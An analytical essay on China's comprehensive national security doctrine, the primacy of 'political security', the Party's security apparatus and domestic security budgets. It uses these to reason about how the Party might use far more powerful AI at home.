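# China's comprehensive national security concept and what it implies for the Party's use of AI at home

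## How the Party keeps order, and what its priorities can tell us about AI

Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, announced the comprehensive national security concept (总体国家安全观) in April 2014, and it has guided the Party's security work since. The doctrine treats food, finance, culture, data and artificial intelligence as matters of national security, alongside armies and borders. "Political security", which in practice means the survival of Communist Party rule, ranks above the rest. The Party already uses AI to police the country, and it sets political rules for chatbots. Nobody knows what it would do at home with far stronger AI, but the ranking is an obvious place to start guessing. It is harder to establish how much the ranking governs what officials do, and how far anyone can reason from it to a situation no government has yet been in. Both questions require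 some knowledge of how the Party keeps order now.

### The Party above the state

Like other countries, China has a cabinet (the State Council), ministries, courts and a legislature, but the Communist Party stands above all of them. Its Politburo, of about two dozen people, and the smaller Politburo Standing Committee decide policy. At each level down to the county, a Party committee directs the government.

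On 2 November 2026 Chen Wenqing, a Politburo member, chaired a full session of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the Party body that supervises the police, courts, prosecutors and civilian intelligence service. The minister of public security, the country's chief judge and its chief prosecutor attended, according to *陈文清主持召开中央政法委员会全体会议* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Those present heard again that the Party's leadership over their work is "absolute". In many countries it would be a scandal for a chief judge to sit on a ruling party's committee beside the police minister, but China's system is designed this way. Party officials also speak for the state abroad. Later that month the foreign ministry announced that Chen would attend a security dialogue with Germany, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official to attend 6th China-Germany security dialogue* (2026).

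According to China Leadership Monitor's *The CCP's Domestic Security Taskmaster*, the central political-legal commission's job is to propose domestic security policy, see that others carry it out, coordinate police and judges, and keep law enforcement officials politically loyal. Provinces, cities and counties have their own political-legal commissions.

The Central National Security Commission ranks above it, though its work is much harder to see. Xi chairs it, and the premier and the head of the legislature are among his deputies. Some Chinese scholars wanted to place the new body under the State Council. As Blanchette (2022) recounts in *The Edge of an Abyss*, the leadership instead made it entirely a Party organ and from about 2018 added local commissions down to the county. On paper, the local bodies run an early-warning system for security risks and "investigate and rectify hidden dangers".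 The central commission met in April 2014, but the press reported no further meeting until April 2018. Cheung (2020), in *The Chinese National Security State Emerges from the Shadows to Center Stage*, doubts that it can really manage such a sprawling and competitive set of agencies. He notes that Xi at first filled key posts with people who knew little about security, which suggests to him that the commission is more a symbol of Xi's personal command than a working headquarters.

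The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, does the daily work of keeping order. Its responsibilities range from traffic to cybersecurity, and Cheung estimates that it has between 1.6 and 2 million people, which is small for a country of 1.4 billion. According to Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, the "political security protection" units of the ordinary police do most of the political spying, although foreigners tend to attribute it to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Pei writes that the Ministry of State Security concentrates on ethnic minorities and people it suspects of foreign connections. The leadership created that ministry in 1983 by merging the police's counter-intelligence department with a Party investigation department. An essay in China Leadership Monitor finds that its "political security" tasks have become far more prominent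 under Xi, in both public rhetoric and governance. This is compatible with Pei's account, since those tasks could have become more prominent while the police still did most of the political spying.

The People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, handles riots and emergencies. Since January 2018 it has answered only to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. The army, which belongs to the Party, backs it up, and the leadership has occasionally used the army against domestic opponents.

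Local governments do most of the rest. They divide neighbourhoods into small grids and assign each to someone who reports on what goes on there. They also pay for much of the apparatus, which for a long time included the local offices of state security. Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical* reports that one city bureau in Guangxi, in the south, spent an average of 40.4 million yuan a year on administration between 1997 and 2004, and 1.43 million on operations, the part that the ministry in Beijing helped to fund. Local Party committees could in practice override the ministry. The figures are old, but they illustrate a lasting difficulty for any ruler in Beijing, who depends on a great many people to carry out orders, even with new technology. China Books Review's interview *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State* (2024) attributes the system's real advantage to its networks of informers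 and state workers.

### Where the preoccupation came from

The Party worried about its survival long before Xi, but it relaxed its control slightly in 1988, when reformers around Zhao Ziyang, then its general secretary, cut the political-legal commission down to a small group with a narrower remit. They were trying to separate the Party from the state, and judges gained some independence. The next spring, protesters filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and in June the leadership sent in the army. By March 1990 it had restored the commission, with orders to tighten control over the police and the courts. The Soviet Union fell apart in 1991. Xi studied that collapse at length, and soon after taking power he told officials he thought the Soviet party had lost because "their ideals and beliefs had been shaken." China's leaders also blamed Western governments for the uprisings that toppled governments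 in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005 (the "colour revolutions"), and in several Arab countries from 2011. When they explain unrest, they constantly refer to "hostile forces", the official term for foreign and domestic actors said to be working against Party rule.

Meanwhile stability maintenance (维稳, *weiwen*), the work of preventing and containing protest, petitioning and organised dissent, expanded greatly. From 1995 the local political-legal commissions coordinated public order in their areas, and a 2003 rule put a senior local leader in charge of each local police force. Zhou Yongkang, police minister from 2002 to 2007 and then head of the central commission until 2012, is the official most associated with the expansion. War on the Rocks, a magazine on security affairs, describes how he modernised domestic intelligence, largely by acquiring and deploying information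 technology. In the summer of 2012 the Central Party School, which Xi then directed, led a discussion in which several writers who shared Zhou's aim argued that his reliance on security operations endangered stability by crowding out propaganda, the supervision of officials and ordinary administration.

Xi took over that November, and Zhou later went to prison. In a 2016 speech Xi named Zhou among five senior figures who had conspired in "political activities". Cheung thinks this apparent plot to block Xi's rise was perhaps the most immediate reason for the turn to security, though little is publicly known about it. In April 2013 the Party's General Office circulated a warning, known as Document No. 9, against seven perils, including constitutional democracy, universal human rights, independent media and civil society. Cheung finds no single outside shock behind any of this. China's surroundings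 had not become much more dangerous by 2013, but its new leaders acted on their belief that they had.

### Whose security

The government defines political security fairly frankly. In its 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, it puts "the security of state power and political systems" at the core and says that for China this means, above all, keeping the Party in power and the socialist system in place. The Chinese term for "security of state power", 政权安全, could equally be translated as "regime security". The Party's standard wording usually adds the authority of the central leadership "with Comrade Xi Jinping as the core".

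Analysts prefer the term "regime security", which means rulers staying in power, whether or not they rule well. Most outside scholars think "political security" means the same thing. Blanchette calls it "CCP security" and concludes that the doctrine in effect ranks the Party as an organisation above the well-being of the Chinese people.

Beijing rejects the contrast between the Party's security and the people's. According to the white paper, the Party, the people and the country form "an inseparable whole", the people's safety is the purpose of all security work, and without political security China would break up and its people would suffer most. The argument should be taken seriously, because state collapse does kill people, and Chinese leaders remember a century of it. But it contains the empirical claim that what protects the Party also protects the public. Where that holds, the two readings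 predict the same conduct, so no evidence can separate them. Their predictions differ only when something would be good for the population and risky for the Party, or the reverse.

"Regime" is also ambiguous because it can mean Xi or the Party, and their security is not the same. Zhou's fall illustrates the difference, since the threat Xi described came from inside the leadership. Cheung argues that campaigns to strengthen the Party's control mainly serve to strengthen Xi's. The distinction could matter a great deal for a technology that a handful of people might control, though it hardly matters for most purposes.

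A decisive AI capability is AI so far ahead of what any domestic opponent or rival has that its holder could settle political contests without broad cooperation. No government is known to have one. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers who will fire, police who will make arrests, clerks who will report what they hear, and local officials who will spend money as they are told. China's security system needs millions of such people, and each can shirk, leak, take bribes or refuse. Better cameras or a more accurate censorship model make them more productive, while a decisive capability would make most of them unnecessary.

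### From a ranking to a forecast

One way to predict how the Party would use AI is to look at the priorities it states in leaders' speeches, laws and white papers. These matter in China because an official's career can depend on reading them correctly. A county leader who learns that political security comes first, for example, also learns that failing to protect it is the failure to fear most. Still, the Party may not act on what it says, and Chinese security texts are broad. The same white paper commits the government to growth, opening up and the rule of law, and an official could quote it to defend a wide range of decisions.

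A government reveals its priorities through what it gives up for them, which shows in its spending, laws, promotions, and choices between conflicting goals. These priorities can differ from the ones in official texts. Cheung found that growth in public security spending slowed modestly in Xi's first six years, and he judged Xi's support for the security state "more equivocal" in funding than in policy, though official budgets leave a lot out. Promotions suggest stronger support. A study in China Leadership Monitor of a new line-up of security leaders found that experience in security work increasingly matters for reaching the top, and that the three main domestic security posts had gone to people close to Xi or central to his agenda.

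Inferring the Party's priorities from its choices can mislead, and growth is the best example. In Cheung's account, development was by far the most important national priority from Deng Xiaoping to Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. Blanchette holds that no goal has ever absorbed as much of the Party's time and resources as staying in power. Both can be right, since decades of rising incomes probably did more to keep the Party in power than policing did. But if a crackdown and a relaxation that helps business both count as evidence that survival comes first, no evidence can disprove the claim. Only choices in which protecting political security meant a visible sacrifice can test it, and even then an observer has to know what the leaders believed at the time. *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking* (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in October 2020, Chinese officials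 came to fear that the US military might provoke a war to influence the American election. The fear was baseless but strong enough that senior US officials had to reassure them. Anyone who watched China's conduct that month without knowing about the fear could easily have misread its aims.

Even if the tests clearly show that political security takes priority whenever it is at stake, they would not settle what the Party would do without its current constraints. Suppose a city's police leave small wage protests alone but arrest anyone who organises across factories. The city's leaders may not mind wage protests, or they may mind them very much but lack the officers to stop them all. The police would act the same way today in either case. But if the city had AI that did the work of fifty thousand officers, the wage protests would continue only if its leaders didn't mind them.

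The Party might repress less if AI made it impossible to overthrow, since rulers who repress because they fear being overthrown would then have less reason to. Its record makes this doubtful but doesn't rule it out. Xi tightened control when China, as Cheung remarks, bore little resemblance to the decrepit Soviet Union of the 1980s, and the alarm of October 2020 arose without any real threat. Leaders who feel unsafe while they are fairly safe may go on feeling unsafe even with a decisive AI capability, if only because they would worry about who else might get it.

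The hardest gap to close seems to be in what we know about the rulers' goals besides survival. If survival really does come first, most of the evidence is about survival, and a long record of putting security first reveals very little about how they rank their other goals. Once AI guarantees the Party's survival with almost no sacrifice of those goals, the rulers' conduct depends on what they want next, which might be national greatness, prosperity, ideological conformity, personal glory or a quiet life.

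So the evidence can support a forecast but not prove one, and its strength depends on how severe the tests were. Seven bodies of evidence are relevant: the doctrine's own texts, the domestic security budget, the security laws passed since 2014, the treatment of Hong Kong, local purchases of facial recognition, the political rules for AI models, and the use of AI by police and local governments. The same three questions apply to each. What did political security require? What did the leadership have to give up to meet that requirement, in growth or in other things it says it wants? Did political security take priority?

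## The 2014 speech and the place of political security

Xi presented the concept on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. The Party has published only the main points of the speech, a few hundred words that officials and scholars have been elaborating ever since. In the current official English text, *A Holistic Approach to National Security*, Xi (2025) says near the start that the Party should make national security its "top priority" in order to secure its leadership role and unite the country behind socialism with Chinese characteristics. He thus mentions the Party's own position before any threat to China, and he names no particular enemy in the published points.

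He went on to argue that China's security problems covered more subjects, a greater range and a longer span of time than ever before in its history. Japan had invaded the country within living memory, so he seems to have meant that the problems had become more varied, not that they had become worse. His answer fits that reading, because it brought nearly everything under one heading and gave each kind of security a role.

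| Kind of security | Role in the official English | Chinese term |
|---|---|---|
| People's security | Ultimate goal | 宗旨 |
| Political security | Fundamental task | 根本 |
| Economic security | Foundation | 基础 |
| Military, cultural and public security | Means of guarantee | 保障 |
| International security | Something to promote, later a "support" | 依托 |

Xi's phrase for political security, 以政治安全为根本, has no word for "task", only 根本, which literally means "root". An earlier official translation, Xi (2021), in *A Holistic View of National Security*, also uses "task", but the government's 2025 white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*, translates the same phrase as "grounded in political security". A fundamental task is one that officials should do before their others, whereas a root matters because of what grows from it. The Chinese permits both readings, and much of the disagreement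 about the doctrine stems from which one its readers prefer.

Xi also told the commission to balance internal and external security, the security of territory and of people, traditional and non-traditional threats, development and security, and China's own security and the world's. Political security is in none of these pairs. The government has since added others, such as vitality and order. One addition, protecting people's rights and maintaining stability (维权 and 维稳), comes fairly close to including it, but even there officials don't have to weigh the Party's hold on power against something else. That omission may be better evidence of political security's rank than any of the adjectives used to describe it.

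The speech covered eleven fields: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. The European Values Center's *Security with Chinese Characteristics in the New Era* includes a chart from *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that lists sixteen. By the time of the white paper there were twenty. The government had replaced "information" with "cyberspace" and added finance, food, overseas interests, space, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology, artificial intelligence and data. It expects to keep adjusting the list.

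Xi's second speech on the subject, to a national security meeting on 17 February 2017, was more practical. He asked for better protection of key networks, fewer industrial accidents and plans for the worst case, and he singled out political, economic, territorial, social and cyberspace security for special effort. The purpose, "in the final analysis", was to protect the people's interests. He also called upholding Party leadership "fundamental to national security", and went straight on to say that every region should have a system of responsibility for security work, with its Party committee in charge. Leadership in that passage therefore mostly means command. But this puts the Party in charge of protecting itself, including deciding whether a strike or a novel threatens it.

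### Does political security come first?

Most outside analysts see political security as the centre of the doctrine. Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, finds that this was true throughout Xi's first decade. She draws on Chen Xiangyang, who directs research on the concept at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. In 2022 Chen summed up China's approach as "internal as main and external as auxiliary" (内主外辅), which Greitens takes as a reminder that the Party has always put internal and political security at the heart of the concept. Chen's phrase is good evidence that Chinese security thinkers put internal security first, but weaker evidence that they put political security first, because a failing bank or a burst dam is an internal danger too.

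The white paper supplies stronger evidence. It has a section whose title means "keep political security in first place", and it calls political security the "lifeline" of national security. (The official English title, "Taking Political Security as the Primary Goal", is awkward because people's security is supposed to be the goal.) It also says that China approaches security "in all other domains" from the standpoint of political security. Its list of China's core interests begins with state power and puts the people's wellbeing after sovereignty, unity and territory. *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security* (Goto 2025), a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also concludes that political security is the most important of the twenty fields. The legislature had already written the ranking into law in 2015. In March 2026, China's planners promised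 to put political security "at the top of the agenda", as translated by EUCLERA, an EU project on Chinese law, in *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

The stated goal, however, is people's security, which Xi put first in his 2014 sentence. He returned to the people's interests in 2017. The word 根本 ("fundamental") is also not reserved for political security. In the white paper, the government calls people's security the "fundamental stance" (根本立场) of security work and the Party's absolute leadership its "fundamental guarantee" (根本保证). It also gives first place to at least four things, namely political security, people's lives and health, development (the "first task") and national security as a whole (the "top priority"). Neither these labels nor the order of the chapters settles which matters most, since people's security comes before political security in the explanation of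 principles and after it in the description of the work.

Official study texts resolve the tension by calling people's security, political security and the national interest an "organic unity" (有机统一). The white paper derives the "inseparable whole" of Party, people and country from the nature of the Party and the form of the Chinese state, not from the Party's record. If the Party by its nature has no interests apart from the people's, then no measure that truly protects its rule can harm the people on balance, and officials never have to choose between protecting the Party and protecting the people.

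In practice the interests of the Party and the people might diverge. Suppose that a county's tap water is making people ill and the county's leaders are to blame. Repairing the waterworks would serve everybody. Telling the public at once would stop some people drinking the water, but it would also bring an angry crowd to the government's gates. One official who believed in the unity of the two interests could argue that unrest would hurt the public more in the end, while another could argue just as sincerely that a Party which hides poisoned water is undermining its own rule. They couldn't settle the argument by appealing to unity, because that idea rules out any conflict between the two interests. Anyone who said publicly that the interests had diverged would risk looking like one of those the government accuses of trying to set the Party and the people against each other.

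Even if political security comes first, it is unclear how much would be enough. A government might treat it as a minimum and turn to other goals once its rule was reasonably safe. "Root" and "lifeline" both fit that reading, since something can be essential without more of it being better. Or a government might want as much political security as it could get. The white paper calls for eliminating political dangers of every kind in good time and mentions no acceptable level of danger, but it also denies that China seeks absolute security. The difference between the two readings is large, because a minimum would leave room for a good deal of growth, comfort and perhaps even dissent. The doctrine's wording doesn't settle which one is intended.

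Hope (2025), in *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, cautions that white papers may not be authoritative statements of policy and may be meant to send particular messages to readers at home and abroad. But a government trying to reassure foreigners would have little reason to exaggerate how much it cares about staying in power. Beijing at first released only a short English abstract of the white paper, and Hope suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that the Party may have wanted some parts to be less explicit for readers abroad. The National Security Strategy for 2021–2025, which the Politburo reviewed in November 2021 and has never published, is a bigger gap in the public record. Officials may therefore be following priorities that outsiders can see only in outline.

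On the public evidence, Xi puts political security first among the things officials must do, and people's security first among the reasons for doing them. Because instructions to officials mostly concern what to do, this gives political security real priority over other kinds of security, though not necessarily over growth. The official line on whether security comes before growth has changed.

### Development and security

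In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. Treating the two as equals raised the status of security, because growth had come first for decades.

*Strengthening Security Through Development and Seeking Development Amidst Security*, a study by the Chinese theorists Li and Wu, traces how Party meetings further raised the status of "coordinating development and security". The Party Congress of October 2017 made it a major principle of government, and three years later a plenum of the Central Committee built it into the guidelines for the next five-year plan. Jamestown Foundation's *A Five-Year Plan for Managed Confrontation* dates the formal fusing of security with economic planning to that plenum. In October 2022 the next Congress added the principle to the Party's constitution.

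At that Congress Xi used the word "security" 91 times in his written report, according to a count Greitens cites, and for the first time gave national security its own section. He called it the "bedrock of national rejuvenation" and wanted it in every part of the Party's and the state's work. The following March he told the legislature that security was "the foundation of development", reversing his statement nine years earlier that development was the foundation of security. Greitens sees a gradual move away from the primacy of growth. She doesn't claim that the idea was new, and points out that Xi had told provincial officials in January 2016 that nothing was possible without security and stability, though he was now saying it much more often.

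The wording has since moved back towards balance. In December 2023 the annual economic conference called for "benign interaction" between good development and good security. In March 2025, as Li and Wu recount, Xi repeated Deng Xiaoping's slogan that development is the hard truth and added that security is a hard truth too. The May 2025 white paper again made development the foundation and described security as the "prerequisite" (前提), which is perhaps slightly stronger than the "condition" that Li and Wu quote from 2014. The white paper also states that not developing is the greatest insecurity of all (不发展是最大的不安全), which is much stronger than the official English translation, "stagnation leads to insecurity".

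The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 shows the same mixture. The planners say they will "continue" to treat economic development as the "central task", and ensuring both development and security comes last of six core principles. The promise about political security appears in chapter 51 of 62. The order of chapters in a Chinese plan isn't a reliable guide to importance, but this layout suggests that the government still cares about growth. According to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, a summary of commentary on the plan, the leadership raised security among the principles to correct officials' long-standing tendency to put development first. If that is right, officials still had this tendency after twelve years of speeches.

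There are good reasons it might persist. Local officials can measure growth, and for years their superiors rewarded them for it, but there is no agreed measure of how well a county has protected national security. Greitens reports that observers worry the shift has left local governments confused, with vague goals and few tools for reaching them. She expects different agencies to weigh the two aims differently. In late September 2026, Xi was still asking for both at once in an instruction to a conference on public safety (Xinhua, *Xi stresses advancing Peaceful China Initiative to safeguard Chinese modernization*, 2026).

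The texts support the claim that the Party moved from putting growth first to giving growth and security roughly equal weight, with security somewhat ahead around 2022 and 2023. They don't support the stronger claim that security has replaced growth as the Party's aim. "Security" here is also much broader than political security. In the 2026 plan it includes farmland, grain reserves, local government debt and an annual output of about 200 million tonnes of crude oil. An elected government that feared a blockade might also give up some growth to pay for larger oil reserves. A rise in security spending or rhetoric is therefore evidence for the priority of political security only where the money or the words were clearly for that kind of security.

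Li and Wu treat development and security as parts of one whole, with no opposition between them, much as the study texts treat the Party and the people. Goto argues instead that China's security laws, some of which reach beyond its borders, discourage foreign investment and so damage the development on which its security depends. This dispute is easier to settle than the one about the Party and the people because investment can be measured. It also matters because a leadership that denies any trade-off between development and security can sacrifice one for the other without having to admit it.

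### Stopping trouble early

In the white paper, the government calls preventing and defusing risks the "core task" of national security work. Greitens describes the whole concept as highly preventive. That emphasis appears in the first lines of the 2014 speech, where Xi urged the Party to stay alert to danger in times of peace. By 2017 he wanted officials to find disputes and deal with them at their source.

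Xi and his colleagues do not spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. Political crises seldom begin as political ones, and may start with unpaid wages, a collapsed lender or a fatal accident. Most such troubles never grow into anything, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones will. Stopping a movement that has spread across a province is much harder than calming a village quarrel, and might fail. A government that fears a large crisis above all will therefore step into many small troubles that would have come to nothing.

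The white paper describes this as blocking the spread of risks between fields, so that non-political risks don't become political ones. The Chinese text also mentions avoiding "cross-infection" (交叉感染), a medical metaphor that the English translation omits. The metaphor fits, because officials who fear political contagion want information about people who have done nothing, much as doctors who fear an epidemic test people who feel well. The Ministry of State Security applied the same reasoning to AI in 2026. According to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), it warned that networks producing cheap, convincing and seemingly human comments could threaten the Party's rule.

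To make prevention routine, the government is building a system of indicators, surveys and statistics meant to monitor risks, assess them and turn warnings into action. The Central National Security Commission approved a document on it in May 2023, along with another on public education about national security. Much of the method is older than computers. Xi has long praised the "Fengqiao experience", a practice from Mao's time in which local people watch for trouble, report it and help to settle it on the spot. Its slogan is that small matters shouldn't leave the village and big ones shouldn't leave the township.

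Prevention protects people as well as the Party. Settling a wage dispute early may get the workers their wages, and the same approach covers fires, epidemics and unsafe factories. The government reported 21,800 workplace accidents in 2024, 11 percent fewer than the year before, and a homicide rate of 0.44 per 100,000 people, which is very low by world standards. These achievements are real, and a resident of a Chinese city could reasonably value them.

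Success is much harder to judge from complaints, though. Li and Wu list a 29.1 percent fall in registered petitions and visits in 2024 among the country's achievements. Petitioning is the official channel for taking a grievance to higher authorities. Local governments may have dealt with the grievances, people may have learned that petitioning was useless or dangerous, or officials may have turned people away before registering their complaints. Any of these would lower the figure, and a superior who judged a county by it would reward them all equally.

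Prevention also has no obvious stopping point. Officials can justify more vigilance either by crediting it for a quiet period or by blaming an incident on too little of it. So far, money, staff and public patience have limited prevention more than the doctrine has.

### Twenty kinds of security

One objection to reading so much into political security is that it is now only one of twenty items on the list. If seeds, satellites and the seabed are all matters of national security, the label may no longer mean much. A ministry that wants money for its laboratories has every reason to call them vital to security, and a county government can't give special attention to everything. On this view, the doctrine is more a way of talking about good government than a plan for keeping the Party in power.

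A related argument is that broad ideas of security are common, and China may only have taken them further. Many governments now include energy, supply chains, disease and cyberattacks in their security planning. The United Nations Development Programme was already promoting a broad idea of "human security" in 1994, which included food, health and the environment.

Both arguments have some merit. Some Chinese scholars share the worry that the concept is too broad. Greitens cites a 2022 article by Zhang Chao and Wu Baiyi on the "oversecuritization trap", but she expects the concept to keep growing. The government denies that its approach amounts to oversecuritization and instead makes that accusation against countries that restrict trade with China in the name of security.

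But the twenty fields are not equal. Officials are instructed to approach all the other fields from the standpoint of political security, and no equivalent instruction exists for food, the polar regions or the seabed. Because a risk in any field might become a political one, a longer list also means more places where officials have to look for political danger. Adding fields can therefore extend political control even if each field receives less money and attention.

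China's concept also differs from those of other countries on this point. The UN's 1994 list included "political security" too, but there it meant that people could live in a society that respected their basic rights, and the state was one of the main things they might need protection from. In Xi's doctrine, political security means protecting the rulers. Many governments define security broadly, and many ruling parties want to stay in power, but it is much less common for a government to make one party's hold on power an official part of national security and rank it first.

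## The domestic security budget

The usual measure of what China spends on domestic security is public security spending (公共安全支出), the official budget category for police, courts, prisons and related bodies. The government planned to spend 1,545 billion yuan nationally in this category in 2025, according to a chart published with an article by 朱 (2025) in *China Youth Daily*. Journalists and scholars have long cited such figures as the cost of keeping the Party in power. They often add that China spends more on policing its people than on defence, which was true on one definition for about a decade but no longer is.

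### What the category contains

Most of the money passes through local governments, which spent 1,246 billion yuan on the category in 2022, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Local Governments' General Public Budget Expenditure 2022* (2023). The police received 799 billion of this, the courts 143 billion and the prosecutors 72 billion. Another 48 billion went to the justice bureaus, whose work includes public legal services and the supervision of offenders in the community. These and a few smaller lines add up to 155 billion less than the total. Prisons have no line of their own, so much of the difference probably went to them, but the accounts don't show what else it includes.

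The category therefore pays for much of ordinary government. It covers judges who hear divorces as well as officers who follow dissidents. Police spending alone is also mixed. The Beijing police (北京市公安局) handle threats to political security, but also road traffic, household registration and foreigners' residence, all under one budget.

English translators use "public security" for both the budget category (公共安全) and the police line inside it (公安). A 2022 figure for "public security" could therefore mean 1,440 billion yuan, the national total for the category, or 833 billion, the national total for the police.

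### What it leaves out

The most important omission is the Ministry of State Security, which publishes no budget, so outsiders don't know how much its spending has grown under Xi. The unexplained 155 billion may include some of the money for its local offices.

The Party's political-legal commissions are mostly missing from the public security figure too. In one year's accounts, the Guangzhou commission (中国共产党广州市委员会政法委员会) had 102.8 million yuan to spend. It recorded 57.8 million under "general public services" and only 2.7 million under public security. These sums are small for a big city, but the commissions have an outsized role. The Shanghai commission (中共上海市委政法委员会) is in charge of coordinating stability maintenance there, so the figure people use to measure this work may barely include the office that directs it.

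A third gap dates from 2018, when the government created a Ministry of Emergency Management and gave it firefighters and some other units from the police and the People's Armed Police. Including emergency management would have added 68.5 billion yuan to the total in 2022. Most of that is for fires and floods, but emergency planning also covers protests. Under a requirement updated in 2025, even education departments must plan for "social security emergencies", which include mass incidents, the official term for protests and riots. The education budget presumably covers the staff time for this planning.

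Local governments also pay for neighbourhood monitoring outside the public security category. In 2022 they spent 11 billion yuan on petition work, 49 billion on grassroots government and community governance, 54 billion on urban enforcement officers (城管), whose duties include clearing street vendors, and 115 billion on subsidies to village committees and village Party branches. These four items total 229 billion yuan, equal to 18 percent of what local governments spent within the public security category. Some of this spending is clearly stability maintenance, but counting all of it would be a large overestimate, because village committees also look after paths and drains. Volunteers who report on their neighbours don't appear in any account because they are unpaid.

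Some offices publish a budget figure without explaining it. The Xinjiang police department (新疆维吾尔自治区公安厅) reported its 2025 income to the nearest hundred yuan, a total of about 1.58 billion yuan, but declined to disclose its functions or structure.

### Central and national totals

The budget report that the government presents each March breaks down only the central government's spending by category. According to CSIS, a think tank in Washington, local governments do most of the spending in nearly all these categories, with defence the main exception. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026) lists central public security spending of 243.848 billion yuan in 2025 and a planned 258.269 billion for 2026. The figure in news reports, 258 billion yuan, up 5.9 percent, is therefore correct but covers only about a sixth of the national total.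 Comparing it with the 2026 defence budget of 1,910 billion yuan would give the false impression that China spends seven times as much on its military as on domestic security.

The other common mistake is overstating the figure by a factor of ten. Chinese accounts use units of 100 million yuan (亿), so they list the 2026 figure as 2,582.69. A translator who reads the unit as a billion gets 2,583 billion yuan, which looks plausible to someone who remembers that the national total is above a trillion.

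No national plan by category was available in March 2026, because local governments draw up their own budgets and the ministry was still collecting them. The 1,545 billion yuan for 2025 is a national figure, but it is planned spending, which can differ from actual spending.

### Three decades of spending

The Finance Ministry's annual accounts for 1992 to 2022 show that public security spending doubled in Xi's first decade, from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1,440 billion in 2022 (about $113 billion to $214 billion at the exchange rates of the time). Total government spending grew about as fast, and public security's share went from 5.6 percent to 5.5 percent. That share is higher than in 1992, but it did not grow over Xi's first decade. The doubling alone is therefore not strong evidence for the priority of political security. The amounts are also in current prices, and wages rose a lot in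 those years, so the extra money did not pay for twice as many police.

Spending was almost flat from 2018 to 2021, partly because firefighters and other units moved to the new emergency ministry. Such transfers can make the figures misleading. Recorded spending on the People's Armed Police fell from 206 billion yuan in 2018 to 124 billion in 2019, but the same official table puts the 2019 amount at 118.7 percent of the year before. The government probably moved units and relabelled their costs, since nothing suggests that it cut the force by 40 percent. The border guards went to the Ministry of Public Security, whose share of the category rose from about 50 percent in 2012 to 57 percent in 2022.

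Local governments also took on more of the spending. Their share rose from below 80 percent before 2000 to 83 percent in 2012 and 86 percent in 2022. The share is similar in the United States, where state and local governments account for about 85 percent of current spending on public order, judging by the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures* (2025).

The regional distribution of domestic security spending is more revealing than the total. In 2012, governments in Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang spent on average 2.8 times as much per resident on domestic security as those in the rest of the country. By 2022 they spent more than three times as much, a difference of about 1,840 yuan per person each year. Tibet and Xinjiang also spend well above what other provinces do relative to the size of their economies.

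### More for the police than for the army?

China's public security spending first exceeded its official defence budget in 2011, but the public security category includes courts and prosecutors as well as police. The police and the People's Armed Police together cost about 485 billion yuan in 2012, well below the official defence budget. The popular claim that China spent more on policing than on defence was therefore literally false even when people began to make it.

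Public security and defence spending had become roughly equal by 2022. Central defence spending was 1,785 billion yuan in 2025 and has recently grown by about 7 percent a year, which implies about 1,450 billion in 2022. Local governments spent another 25 billion on defence that year. For 2025, the chart in *China Youth Daily* combines diplomacy and defence at 1,877 billion yuan. Diplomacy accounts for about 65 billion of that, which leaves about 1,812 billion for defence. Planned public security spending was about 15 percent lower than the defence figure.

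Other definitions give other answers:

| Year and definition | Domestic security (billion yuan) | Defence (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, police and People's Armed Police only | 978 | about 1,475 |
| 2022, whole public security category | 1,440 | about 1,475 |
| 2022, adding emergency management, petitions, urban enforcement, community and village bodies | about 1,740 | about 1,475 |
| The same, with defence 30–40 percent above the official figure | about 1,740 | about 1,920–2,070 |
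| 2025 plan, whole public security category | 1,545 | about 1,812 |

The old claim holds in the third line, but only because that line includes nearly everything that could be counted as domestic security and leaves the military figure uncorrected. According to CSIS, leading unofficial estimates put real defence spending about 30 to 40 percent above Beijing's figure, and the fourth line is based on the assumption that this was also true in 2022. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because estimates of real military spending often count the People's Armed Police as soldiers, in which case they should be removed from the domestic column. CSIS also mentions a study that adjusts for China's lower prices and puts defence spending at about twice the official budget. Such an adjustment would raise the police budget as well, because police officers are also paid in yuan.

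The 2025 domestic security total would reach the official defence figure only if the Ministry of State Security's hidden spending at home were about 267 billion yuan, nearly a third of what the whole police force cost in 2022. Spending on that scale isn't impossible, but nobody has shown it.

### Shares of the budget and the economy

The government planned to spend 29,700.5 billion yuan in 2025, including 1,545 billion on the police and courts. That was 5.2 percent of the total, slightly less than in 2022. Actual total spending was lower than planned, at 28,740 billion yuan. If the police and courts still spent their full budget, their share was 5.4 percent, which was no higher than in 2022.

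China's GDP was 140.188 trillion yuan in 2025, according to 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), the official statistical communiqué, so public security spending was about 1.1 percent of GDP.

Governments at all levels in the United States spent $550 billion on public order and safety in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investments* (2025). That was about 1.9 percent of the country's GDP of roughly $29 trillion. On these numbers, the United States, which has competitive elections, spends a much larger share of its income on keeping order than China does.

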